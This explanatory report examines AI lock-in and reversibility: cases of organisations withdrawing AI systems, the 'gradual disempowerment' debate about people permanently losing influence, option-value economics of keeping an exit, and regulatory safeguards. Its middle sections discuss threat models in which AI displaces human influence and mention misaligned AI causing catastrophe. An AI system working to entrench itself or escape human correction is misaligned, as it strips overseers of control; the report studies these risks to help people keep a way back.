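| The same supplier's other models | GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | OpenAI | A few days | Attachment to one model |
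| The same supplier's other models | GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | OpenAI | Permanent | Attachment to one model |
| The same supplier's other models, or a rival's | Two Anthropic models, June 2026 | The Commerce Department | 19 days | Coping with an outage |
| People | Student use of AI in New York and Los Angeles, 2026 | The school districts | Announced in September | Function lock-in, where teachers had stayed |
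| People, or a slower route | Waymo's freeway rides, November 2026 | California, then Waymo | From 11 November | Function lock-in, where most people still drive |
| People, and ChatGPT by other routes | ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | The data protection authority | About four weeks | Function lock-in, after four months of use |

None of these attempts failed. But in every case where people took work back, most of the capacity to do it without AI was still there, because the AI was new, handled only a small share of the work, or had never replaced the staff. The employers who rehired people within months of cutting their jobs were in a similar position, since many of their former staff were still looking for work.

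### The withdrawals nobody tries

People tend to attempt the withdrawals that they expect to survive, and the Pentagon's rules for removing Claude reflected this. Davies could exempt "mission-critical activities" from the deadline where "no viable alternative exists", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). The order was therefore strictest where removal was feasible, and any use that was locked in could be exempted. The number of exemptions Davies granted would be better evidence about lock-in than the 90% figure.

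Some evidence suggests that the government also made an exception for an Anthropic product it could not easily replace. Two sources told Axios that in April the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was using the company's new model, Mythos Preview, despite the ban (*Scoop*, 2026). Anthropic had given only about 40 organisations access to Mythos because it could carry out cyberattacks, and most of them were using it to look for weaknesses in their own systems. In August the San Francisco court noted that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in several sensitive areas. The agency started using Mythos after the ban, so this was not a failed withdrawal, but it suggests that the government was more willing to give up Anthropic's technology where another company sold something similar.

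Selection can also make leaving look harder than it usually is. Firms often drop AI tools that disappoint or are too expensive, and journalists rarely report it. They cover a withdrawal when there is a lawsuit, a protest or a safety scare. This is a good reason not to treat the Pentagon's seven months as typical. The unreported withdrawals do less to correct the opposite bias, which makes leaving look easier, because a tool that a firm can drop without anyone noticing probably never did much of the firm's work.

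None of the cases involves an organisation that had relied on AI for many years, had let its staff go, and then tried to give the work back to people. This may be because AI has not been in wide use for long enough. It may also be because managers who know that rebuilding would cost too much renew the contract instead of announcing a withdrawal. They usually do not have to explain why, so outsiders cannot tell whether they renewed for this reason or because they were satisfied with the product. The Department of Health and Human Services was unusual in having to justify its purchase of more Claude in public, and it gave continuity as a reason.

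## Could small delegations end in a permanent loss of human influence?

The organisations that withdrew an AI system could still get help from rival suppliers or from staff who had worked without AI. If every office, firm and ministry delegated its work over the same period, that help might no longer be available. On the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment, people would then lose their influence over society. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the loss could be permanent.

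### Why institutions look after people

Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why economies, states and cultures give people roughly what they want. People partly steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. People also have influence simply because institutions need them. Firms need workers, who spend their wages on things they want. In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Governments need people to pay taxes and staff the police and army, so they have a reason to keep the population healthy and reasonably content. Culture needs people to make it and pass it on.

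AI could remove this need. A firm that replaces its workers with AI can undercut one that doesn't, and a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. People might stay rich while making a shrinking share of the decisions, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In the absolute version, people struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

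The process could start before AI is good enough to do the work. If employers and students expect AI to take over an occupation, they stop investing in the skills it requires, which makes AI more likely to take it over. The benefits office did something similar when it skipped its trainee intake.

Losses in one area then cause losses in others. For example, a government might try to protect people's incomes by taxing AI companies. But those companies would have more and more money to influence policy and public opinion, and could win rules that made them even richer.

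### Which steps have support?

| Step | Support that Kulveit and colleagues give | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | Economies run on human labour and spending, and regimes that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed | How much is due to need, and how much to law, votes and sympathy |
| AI becomes a better choice than people for almost all work | Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, whereas AI can also take over the reasoning around them | Whether people will still prefer other people for some work |
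| Institutions then serve people less | An argument from incentives | No modern society has yet stopped needing most of its people |
| Losses in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another | Examples of how money buys political influence | Whether a state that still answers to voters could stop the process |
| People cannot recover their influence | Oppressive regimes have always depended on people, and AI could end that | Whether people would have other ways to recover |

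Welfare benefits are an apparent counterexample to the first step. In a comment on *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches*, Kulveit's post about how people respond to the argument, one reader asks why modern economies support so many people who don't take part in them. Another reader answers that people who work care about relatives who can't. A third compares countries that need skilled workers, where rulers pay for schools and roads, with countries that can live off a gold mine near a port. These answers don't establish what would happen if hardly anyone worked, because people on benefits today have relatives and fellow voters whose work the state still needs.

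The last step of the argument, that the loss would be permanent, is the weakest. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss "effectively irreversible", and their summary treats it as "global and permanent" to argue that it could lead to extinction. Their main support is that past regimes needed human cooperation and could collapse without it. If they are right that AI could replace that cooperation, people could no longer count on a bad system collapsing this way, but they might still have other ways to regain influence, such as a court ruling, an election or a split among those in power.

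Still, the argument adds a second way that lock-in could happen. The cost of going back rose in the benefits office, but gradual disempowerment could lock people in even if the cost of reversal stayed the same, because their means of paying and organising shrink.

### Would everyone lose influence?

Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that wages could disappear but points out that some people would still own shares, land and companies. AI could invest on their behalf, and governments could tax any income AI systems earned for themselves. This would probably lead to extreme inequality, with a small group of people holding most of the power. Davidson thinks the people at the top could lose control too, but probably only if the AI were misaligned, meaning it did not reliably pursue what they wanted. Davidson guesses that, if researchers solve that problem, the disempowerment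 of all humans is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Defenders of the argument reply that income from capital depends on a state willing to protect property. Someone who loses their savings today can still earn a wage, but in a world without wages they could not. The reply about taxes has a similar weakness. Kulveit calls it a shell game, in which specialists in one part of society tend to assume that another part will solve the problem. An economist may rely on the state to redistribute income, while a political scientist relies on citizens' economic power to hold the state accountable.

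For most people, it would make little difference whether they lost their influence to AI systems or to a few hundred owners. The loss would be easier to reverse if it went to owners, because they could choose to give some influence back, but the people who wanted that change would be unable to make it themselves.

Davidson also objects to treating every handover as a loss, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and an AI that reliably served their interests might decide better than they do. Refusing to hand over decisions could then be a grave mistake. This is a good reason not to measure disempowerment by counting delegated decisions. People keep a kind of influence over a decision they delegate as long as they can take it back.

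### Accumulating harm and growing entrenchment

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes another way small steps could end in catastrophe. Many smaller harms from AI weaken society's ability to recover, until a shock that it could once have survived causes a collapse. Kasirzadeh imagines a 2040 in which automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, false content has ruined public debate, and surveillance has destroyed trust. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people don't believe their governments, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

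In Kulveit and colleagues' account, humans could permanently lose influence without such a shock, and the economy may look healthy throughout. Kasirzadeh's scenario would be easier to notice because many of the harms are visible long before the collapse.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity losing its future, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected. Kasirzadeh cites COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows how far a shock can spread, but most of those economies and supply chains later recovered, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

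In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill suggests how a temporary arrangement could become permanent. Suppose the leaders of a world government can secure their power for ten years. They use that time to secure another twenty, and then use the twenty to secure another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", because each period gives the leaders enough time to secure a longer one.

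Longer periods can make power permanent only if the risk of losing it in each period also shrinks fast enough. If the leaders have a 90% chance of surviving each period, their chance of lasting through the first three, or 70 years, is 73%. Their chance of lasting through ten, or 10,230 years, is 35%, and it keeps falling towards zero. If the risk instead halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, their chance of staying in power never drops below 81%.

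These leaders are trying to keep power, whereas nobody in the benefits office is trying to make AI permanent. But MacAskill thinks that bad lock-in could also happen gradually, without anyone starting from a long-term plan. The point of no return might come well before anyone could keep an arrangement in place indefinitely. If so, people who waited for proof that a system could last forever would act too late.

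The same process could also work in people's favour. MacAskill imagines a country that pauses advanced AI development for a month, finds that it needs more time to think, and extends the pause. One reader points out that the leaders' aim stays the same throughout, while people who pause to reflect may change their minds about what they want, so it is less clear that one pause would lead to a longer one.

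### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. leave out most of what societies do when a technology threatens them. In Jedlička's reading, their scenarios include positive feedback, in which each loss leads to further losses, but no negative feedback, in which a loss provokes a reaction that limits it.

Jedlička gives many examples of such reactions. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike and tried to sabotage models by corrupting their training data. American screenwriters struck in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than the machine breakers did.

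Jedlička expects the European Union, with its tradition of protecting workers, to absorb job losses better than the United States, and expects China's Communist Party to keep tighter control over how people use AI. A loss of influence in one country might therefore not happen everywhere. This is a strong objection to the word "global" in Kulveit and colleagues' summary. If people in even one large region stayed capable of running its institutions, other regions could learn from them. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to displace those who hold back from using AI, but they do not show that it would displace a whole continent.

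Neither Kulveit and colleagues nor Kasirzadeh appear to have answered Jedlička, though both papers contain parts of an answer. Kasirzadeh draws the path to collapse as a zigzag to allow for local recoveries, and asks how to tell when negative feedback can no longer contain the damage. In Kasirzadeh's account, citizens also resist, but governments respond with more surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts and regulation, and argue that AI would weaken them, for example because workers have less bargaining power when their employer can use AI instead. Jedlička is therefore wrong that the scenarios contain no negative feedback, but right that they give little indication of how strong it might be.

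Historical examples partly support both sides. In an interview with Wilbin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, compares humanity to the English monarchy, which went from absolute power to a ceremonial role. English kings resisted losing power. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688. Jedlička is right to expect conflict, but in this case it did not preserve the kings' influence. The machine breakers did not stop mechanisation either, and Jedlička concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived.

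### When resistance is strong enough

A small model with invented numbers helps to locate the disagreement. Let *h* be people's influence over society, from 0 to 1. Competition lowers it by a fixed amount *d* each year, and resistance raises it:

rate of change of *h* = *c*·*h*·(1 − *h*) − *d*

As people lose influence, their reasons to resist grow but their means of resisting shrink. The factor (1 − *h*) stands for the reasons and *h* for the means. The parameter *c*, here 0.2, sets the strength of resistance.

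If *d* is 0.04, influence falls from 1 and settles at about 0.72. People lose some influence but keep the rest, much as Jedlička would expect. If *d* is 0.06, resistance can never keep up, because it adds at most 0.05 a year. Influence reaches zero after about 51 years, compared with 17 if nobody had resisted. The decline is slowest in the middle, taking about 19 years to go from 0.6 to 0.4, and people living through those years could easily believe they had nearly stopped it.

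The model also has a point of no return. Suppose influence has settled at 0.72 and *d* then rises from 0.04 to 0.06. If *d* returns to 0.04 within about 35 years, influence recovers to 0.72. At about that point, influence falls below 0.28 without any abrupt change. If *d* returns to 0.04 later, influence still falls to zero, even though competition is no stronger than it was at the start.

The model leaves out a lot, since real influence isn't a single number and competitive pressure isn't constant. But it suggests that to refute gradual disempowerment, critics have to show more than that people will resist. They have to show that people will resist strongly enough while they still can. According to *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, Subramanyam Sahoo (2026) argues that people may not. In Sahoo's account, people delegate because AI is more efficient, lose abilities as a result, and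 find it increasingly hard to resist.

Jedlička also allows for this outcome. A failed revolt can strengthen those in power and delay change for decades, or even set a society's course permanently. Jedlička's main claim, that the future will be less smooth and less uniform than the scenarios suggest, could be true even if some societies ended up disempowered.

### Does slow adoption leave time to adapt?

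Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) take a calmer view in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to change society profoundly but slowly. A new model affects society only after somebody builds a useful product from it, people learn to use the product, and organisations and laws adapt. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, gives the example of a language model that becomes a legal research tool, which law firms must then be persuaded to adopt. Each stage takes time and gives people a chance to intervene.

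Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to come slowly even if AI itself improves very fast, so the rapid technical progress of 2026 doesn't refute them. Evidence about adoption is more relevant, and some of it points to faster change, such as the rapid spread of OpenAI's coding agent and the Pentagon's early reliance on Claude. But one product or one department can change much faster than a whole society. Narayanan and Kapoor also complain that people can't agree on how fast AI is spreading now, and they want to measure the present better before making more predictions.

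Slow adoption has a drawback when it comes to lock-in, because whatever delays a technology's adoption can also delay its removal. Narayanan and Kapoor mention air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite obvious drawbacks. They use it to show how slowly institutions adopt new technology, but it is equally good evidence that institutions are slow to abandon old technology. People may also fail to adapt even when change is slow, as the benefits office did over nine years.

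Narayanan and Kapoor want institutions to become resilient, meaning able to react quickly to effects that nobody predicted, rather than simply wait. Davidson is more willing to wait, and suggests leaving most of the work on gradual disempowerment until later. Davidson argues that because it would unfold slowly, people could study it as it happened and respond more effectively than they could today, perhaps with the help of powerful AI.

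This argument applies Lindblom's defence of small steps to a whole civilisation, and it has the same weakness, because people may know more later but no longer be able to act on what they know. Davidson replies that if even the most powerful people were losing control, they would have an enormous incentive to fix the problem. But a strong incentive, which the manager of the benefits office also had by year nine, does not guarantee that they could fix it.

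### What to watch for

Some future observations would favour one side over the other:

| Question | Evidence for gradual disempowerment | Evidence for its critics |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to total AI use after a ban or a strike? | Use moves elsewhere or out of sight | Use falls and stays lower |
| What happens to countries that restrict AI? | They fall behind and drop the restrictions | They keep the restrictions and remain prosperous |
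| How do governments treat people whose work they don't need? | Support and political rights shrink as labour's share of income falls | Support grows to replace lost wages |
| How do regulators respond to visible harm? | Their responses get slower and weaker as they rely more on AI | They keep stepping in at least as quickly as before |

Resistance to AI can change the form of delegation without reducing it. Pupils banned from using AI at school may use it at home, for example. A union may win a promise that people will make every final decision, but its members may then approve whatever the AI proposes. To find out whether resistance works, researchers would have to measure how much work people do themselves rather than rely on official rules.

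Early victories would not settle the matter, however, because both sides can expect people to win some fights while employers and governments still need them. A better test is whether resistance weakens as that need declines. Researchers could compare strikes at similar employers that have delegated different amounts of work to AI, and record how much of the work continued and what the strikers won. In the second year, a strike by the forty caseworkers would have stopped nearly all decisions on benefit claims. In the ninth, the eleven who remained could have stopped the appeals, but the system would have kept deciding simple claims.

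## How much is it worth paying to keep a way back?

If the benefits office had kept training caseworkers, it could have refused to pay when its supplier tripled the price. But the training would have cost money every year, including the years when the price stayed low. Economists judge this kind of expense by its option value, the value of keeping a choice open until people know more.

### Forests and a ring road

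Two 1974 papers on irreversible development set out the main result. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* studied how to manage natural resources when the effects of a decision are uncertain. Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* examined a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. A planner who waits can still build the road next year, knowing more about what the forest is worth, but a planner who builds today can't undo it. Building today is therefore justified only if it is better than waiting and then choosing well, which is a stricter test than whether benefits exceed costs on average. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages take irreversible steps too often, even if they don't mind risk.

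Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument in equations. Let X be how much better it will be next year to develop the land than to preserve it. Nobody knows X yet. If E stands for the average over everything that might happen, the option value is

E[max(X, 0)] − max(E[X], 0).

The first term applies to a planner who learns X before choosing and develops only if X is positive. The second applies to a planner who must choose knowing only the average of X. The difference is never negative, because a planner who learns X can ignore it.

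### A worked example

Suppose the benefits office can hand its simple claims to an AI system now and gain 10 in the first year. After that, there is a 0.6 probability that the system works well and the office gains another 30, and a 0.4 probability that it works badly and the office loses 60. If the office waits a year, it gives up the first 10 but learns from other offices how well the system worked, and adopts it only if it worked well. The numbers are invented and ignore interest.

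| | If the system turns out well (60%) | If it turns out badly (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, with no exit | 10 + 30 = 40 | 10 − 60 = −50 | 4 |
| Wait a year | 30 | 0 | 18 |
| Adopt now, with an exit that costs 5 to use | 10 + 30 = 40 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 26 |

Adoption without an exit is worth 4, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, but waiting is worth 18. Adoption without an exit would have to yield more than 24 in the first year to beat waiting, although anything above 6 would pass the cost-benefit test.

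Economists use "option value" for two different amounts here. Fisher's formula gives 18 because, without any news, the office would do nothing next year, since adopting would lose 6 on average. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, compares waiting with the best the office could do if it had to commit today, which gives 18 − 4 = 14. Fisher argued that the option values used for environmental decisions and for business investment are equivalent. *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* disputes this, because the investment version also counts what people gain or lose by postponing, apart from any news. In the example, the office loses 4 by postponing.

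With an exit that costs 5 to use, adoption is worth 26. An office that would adopt in any case should pay up to 22 for the exit. An office that would otherwise wait should pay only up to 8, because waiting is already worth 18. These limits include upkeep. If the exit costs 3 a year to maintain and the bad news arrives after eight years, even the first office will have spent 24 on an exit worth 22.

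Estimates from real decisions are scarce and vary widely. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to other countries. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the chance to wait a year and learn more was worth over 75% of what people would pay on average for the clean-up.

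### An exit that may not work

In the table, the exit always works. Suppose instead that it works with probability q, and that the office suffers the full loss of 60 if it fails. Adoption is then worth 4 + 22q, which is better than waiting only if q is more than 14/22, or about 64%.

An office that is 95% sure it can exit will value adoption at 24.9 and go ahead. If the exit would really work only 30% of the time, adoption is worth 10.6 and the office should have waited. It will probably never find this out, because six times in ten the system turns out well and nobody tries to leave. The manager then remains confident about the exit and uses that confidence to justify the next step.

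This mistake is easy to make because q is the chance that the exit will work when bad news arrives, which may be years after adoption. The benefits office could easily have taken back its simple claims in year five but not in year nine, so a decision can have step reversibility and still a very low q. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), an investor's model of how firms should adopt AI, repeats a warning from earlier research that a later decision counts as an option only if the right to make it is credible and the possible loss is limited.

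The office can also calculate what testing an exit is worth. Suppose it thinks the exit is equally likely to work or fail, and a test before adoption would show which. If the exit works, the office would adopt and get 26, and if it doesn't, the office would wait and get 18, for an average of 22. Without the test it would wait and get 18, so the test is worth 4. But an office that is 95% sure its exit works would value the same test at only 0.7, so overconfident offices see the least reason to test.

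Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. Each industry can switch to a new technology that may prove harmful, and may then be unable to switch back. Their rule for when to adopt multiplies the entire expected loss by the chance of getting stuck, so if every industry could certainly switch back, each should adopt as soon as the new technology produced more than the old one. In their example, where the chance of harm is 20% and half the industries would get stuck, it is best to spread adoption over about 40 years. That rises to almost 60 if the technology improves faster, because a more powerful technology also does more damage when it goes wrong. They based some of these inputs on a survey and forecasts and chose plausible guesses for the rest, so the timescales are only illustrative.

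### Learning while waiting

The office in the example can learn by waiting because other offices go first. If they all wait for one another, nobody learns anything, so waiting is worth nothing and adopting without an exit, which is worth 4, becomes the better choice. If waiting has an even chance of revealing the truth, it is worth 9, and an exit that works 23% of the time is good enough.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) makes this point against Acemoglu and Lensman, who assume that society learns about the danger simply as time passes. Gans finds that the chance to learn is a reason to adopt faster when harms show up only in use and adoption is reversible. But when laboratory tests can reveal the harms and adoption is irreversible, a regulator who would otherwise have gone ahead should hold back. Gans assumes that the regulator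 knows whether adoption is reversible. A regulator who wrongly believed that it was would speed up when caution was needed.

A pilot may let an office learn without committing itself. Suppose the benefits office gives the AI system a tenth of its simple claims for a year, with no exit for that tenth. If the pilot reveals everything, it is worth 1 + 18 − 2.4 = 16.6, nearly as much as waiting for other offices' news. Gans assumes that the chance of detecting a harm equals the share of work handed over to the AI, which makes small pilots less informative. On that assumption, the office would have to hand over at least a quarter of its claims before a year without bad news justified handing over the rest.

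A pilot also reveals some problems better than others. Caseworkers who still decide nine claims in ten will notice if the system makes mistakes on the tenth. But because they stay in practice and keep training newcomers, the pilot cannot show how hard it would be to go back once the system decides every claim.

Regulators often don't know how AI companies learn about the dangers of their products. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a company that learns about a technology both by expanding it and by waiting, but cannot undo an expansion. They prove that the regulator's best protection against the worst case is a cap on expansion that changes as new information arrives. This resembles Lindblom's small steps, except that the regulator treats each step as permanent.

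### What delay can lose for good

Waiting costs the office 10 in the example, but some delays do far more harm. The OECD points out that a government that acts early on climate change may spend money it cannot recover, while one that waits for better science may allow warming it cannot reverse. Similarly, a better decision next year won't restore the homes that claimants lose during a slow manual review.

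*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) takes this argument to its extreme. It compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. People alive today will die without medical advances that such AI might bring, so from their point of view even a high risk of catastrophe may often be worth accepting. The paper considers only the interests of existing people, and Bostrom cautions in the online version that a full answer would have to include other important factors. One is the chance of human extinction, which would also prevent all later generations from existing.

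A delay can also end before safety research has achieved enough. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a leading AI laboratory that must keep its monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling without letting a rival catch up. In this scenario, safety research has to cut the danger of the final model about 57-fold. Even if the laboratory devoted all its computing power to this research, it would need about 17 months, and it has at most 30 before a rival could overtake it. If the research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, it would take more than 34 months, and the laboratory could not both stay below the ceiling and stay ahead of its rival. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and the scenario relies on the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project.

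### When nobody knows the odds

The 64% threshold depends on a 40% chance that the system turns out badly, and a real office would have little basis for the 40% figure. The table varies that chance, keeps the amounts the same, and shows how reliable the exit must be for adoption to be better than waiting.

| Chance that the system turns out badly | How often the exit must work |
|---|---|
| 10% | Adoption is better even without an exit |
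| 20% | 18% |
| 40% | 64% |
| 60% | 79% |
| 80% | 86% |
| 100% | 91% |

If the exit works more than 91% of the time, adopting is the better choice however likely harm is, because the office collects 10 in the first year and can then almost always leave for 5. A reliable exit can therefore partly make up for not having a forecast, and checking whether an office can still do its own work is usually easier than predicting what AI will do to it.

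The office still needs some idea of how large the loss could be. If the worst case cost 600 instead of 60 and the chance of harm were 40%, the exit would have to work about 97% of the time. The OECD adds that waiting may reveal the odds, though it offers no benefit if they can never be known.

### Who pays for the exit?

So far the office has borne the whole loss of 60. Suppose it bears only 20, and the other 40 falls on claimants whom the system wrongly refuses. Adoption without an exit is now worth 20 to the office instead of 4. That beats waiting, so the office adopts, and it will pay at most 6 for an exit. An exit priced at 7 would still be worth buying for the office and claimants together, because adoption would be worth 19 to them after paying for the exit, compared with 18 for waiting. But the office would turn it down and adopt without one.

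Acemoglu and Lensman find the same problem among firms, which adopt a new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage it may cause. *Options, Quasi Options, and the Opportunity to Develop a Resource* likewise finds that private developers invest more than is best for society. Acemoglu and Lensman's remedy is a tax on using the new technology until its risks are clearer. The tax is highest in industries that are least likely to be able to switch back and whose firms would bear the smallest share of the damage. A government setting the tax would need to know how easily each industry could switch back, and firms that want to adopt the technology have a reason to exaggerate this.

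Even within a single organisation, a manager who skips a year's trainee intake can show the saving in that year's budget, while the consequences of having no way back may fall years later on a successor, a ministry or people who have not yet claimed a benefit. None of them had a say in whether to pay for the trainees.

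## Which safeguards keep a sequence of AI decisions reversible?

An office willing to pay to keep its AI decisions reversible has to know what would stop it from reversing them. Portable data and several suppliers protect against vendor lock-in. Fallback capacity, maintained through regular unaided practice, protects against function lock-in. Limits set in advance and expiry dates help people who can see where a sequence leads but keep putting off the decision to stop. Because step-by-step approval doesn't cover the combined effect of the steps, someone also has to review that effect from time to time. These safeguards can't replace one another, and most of the rules now in force provide only for portable data and several suppliers.

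### Being able to change supplier

Four sets of rules in the European Union and the United States bear on how easily an organisation can leave an AI supplier.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), for EU financial firms | In force | Vendor lock-in, and loss of the skills needed to supervise a supplier |
| EU Data Act, for providers of cloud and similar services | Applicable since 12 September 2025, with amendments proposed | Vendor lock-in only |
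| Office of Management and Budget memo M-25-22, for US federal agencies | Applies to contracts put out to tender since 30 September 2025 | Vendor lock-in and, weakly, the failure to stop |
| General Services Administration AI clause, for US federal contracts | Mandatory in new contracts since 19 October 2026, ahead of formal rulemaking | Mainly misuse of government data, though agencies may also suspend a model at any time |

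DORA is the most demanding. Article 28, in the copy published by Springlex (2022), requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to have an exit strategy for any digital service that supports a critical or important function. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024) requires a documented exit plan for each such contract, which the firm must review and test periodically. The plan must allow for long outages, bad service and a contract that ends without warning, and its timetable must fit the contract's notice periods. The Pentagon, which came to regret relying on a single model, had to do much of this planning after it had decided to stop using that model.

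A firm can still mistake the right to leave for the ability to leave. According to RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms*, Copla, a company that advises on DORA, argues that most financial institutions think a termination clause and a notice period are enough to let them leave. Copla has a commercial reason to say so, but its argument fits the benefits office, which also had the right to end its contract at any renewal.

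Regulators have limited power over the suppliers themselves. DORA (text on EUR-Lex) lets them fine a critical supplier up to 1% of its average daily turnover per day for at most six months, or less than two days' turnover in total. The fines apply to suppliers that withhold information or obstruct an inspection, but not to those that only reject a regulator's recommendations. In that case, regulators can name the supplier publicly and eventually order financial firms to stop using it. They will hesitate to give that order if the firms can't carry it out, so the exit plans also protect the regulators' authority.

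DORA comes closer than the other rules to protecting skills. The European Commission requires firms to keep enough "skills, experience and knowledge" to oversee their contracts. But supervising a supplier takes different skills from doing the supplier's work. A bank could comply by having a tested plan to replace one credit-scoring model with another, even if nobody there could assess a loan unaided.

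The Data Act requires suppliers to help customers move to a competitor, and from 12 January 2027 they may no longer charge for switching. However, the European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, two months after the act began to apply, and Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026) describes cloud switching as one of the main points of dispute. The law firm Taylor Wessing says the proposal would apply lighter rules to custom-made services other than basic computing infrastructure. Another firm, SKW Schwarz, says small providers would have to help only where this is technically feasible and economically reasonable. In mid-2026 the EU's member states were still negotiating a text that also covers penalties for leaving a contract early, according to Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*.

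The exception for custom-made services could matter a lot for AI, because a system that a supplier has fitted to one office's files and procedures is more likely than an ordinary chatbot to count as custom-made and is also harder to replace.

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget memo tells agencies to look for obstacles to leaving a supplier during product demonstrations. Once an agency decides not to renew a contract, it should work out with the supplier how to transfer its data. The memo does not tell agencies to keep staff who can work without AI, and it exempts intelligence agencies and national security systems, where a sudden loss of AI could do the most damage. Later guidance from the same office covers bias in models' answers and what suppliers must disclose about their models, according to Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*.

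The General Services Administration's clause may have become weaker on lock-in as it developed. The March 2026 draft required open data formats and interfaces to prevent "vendor lock-in", according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*. In July the Business Software Alliance (2026), which represents large software companies, asked the agency to revise the portability terms in its second draft. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the final version but does not mention portability, so it is unclear how much of the portability terms remains. The agency could still change the clause because formal rulemaking continues (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

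The final clause makes a supplier liable for part of the cost of removing its system, up to 25% of the order's value, but only if the agency ends the contract for cause. In the June draft, the cause had to be a failure to correct breaches of the government's "unbiased AI principles", according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). An agency that left because the price had tripled would pay for the removal itself.

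Portability fails as a safeguard when an office can get all its files in an open format but its prompts, checks and templates work properly with only one model. Buying from a second supplier fails if that supplier never handles real cases, or if both suppliers rent the same underlying model. An office could keep the second supplier in use by sending it, say, one case in twenty all year round. The safeguard is weakening if that share shrinks towards zero, or if each test of the exit plan takes longer than the last.

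### Keeping people able to do the work

No comparable rule makes an organisation keep people who can work without AI. But there are precedents from older technologies, and the US Navy's return to celestial navigation is among the best documented. Navigators once found a ship's position by measuring the angles of stars with a sextant. Satellite navigation was far more accurate, and in 2000 the Navy began replacing sextants and charts with computers, according to Michigan Public (2016). Learning the new system took time that officers would otherwise have spent on the old one. "We don't have infinite training time available," said Rear Admiral Michael White, the head of Navy training.

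Accounts differ on when the U.S. Navy stopped teaching celestial navigation. According to the Navy's own account, Arneson's *Charting a New Course* (2015), the Naval Academy dropped the subject in 2006. The Los Angeles Times (2015) reports that the full course ended in the late 1990s and that training in the fleet stopped in 2006. The Navy restored the training for ship navigators in 2011 and later planned to extend it to enlisted sailors, according to Yachting's *U.S. Navy celestial navigation*. The Academy resumed teaching it in 2015 because of worries about cyberattacks and satellite or electrical failures. Lieutenant Commander Ryan Rogers, who helped run the Academy's navigation department, said the trouble with relying on computers was that "there's no backup".

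The restored teaching took up only three hours of an existing course, with homework and tests from a standard textbook. About 600 midshipmen a year also encountered the subject on summer training cruises. The Navy added it to the manual of skills that every new officer must have, which makes it harder to cut quietly in a later budget.

Graduates of the course probably couldn't navigate by the stars straight away, according to HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars*, and one person it interviewed thought that learning to use a sextant in practice could fill a year of classes. Ocean Navigator reported that the Navy was planning more advanced training, including sextant work, for the enlisted specialists who assist with navigation. The three hours therefore restored only a basic familiarity with the skill, and the Navy still had to train a smaller group to use it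 competently.

A smaller group may be enough for a ship, which needs only a few people who can find its position. HeraldNet reports that even a skilled navigator may be several miles out, where satellites are accurate to within yards, but several miles is good enough to cross an ocean. The benefits office would need dozens of people to keep up with its claims, and their knowledge would go out of date faster because benefit rules change much more than the positions of the stars. The office could still plan a rougher fallback, in which staff decide only the most urgent claims by hand and make provisional payments on the rest.

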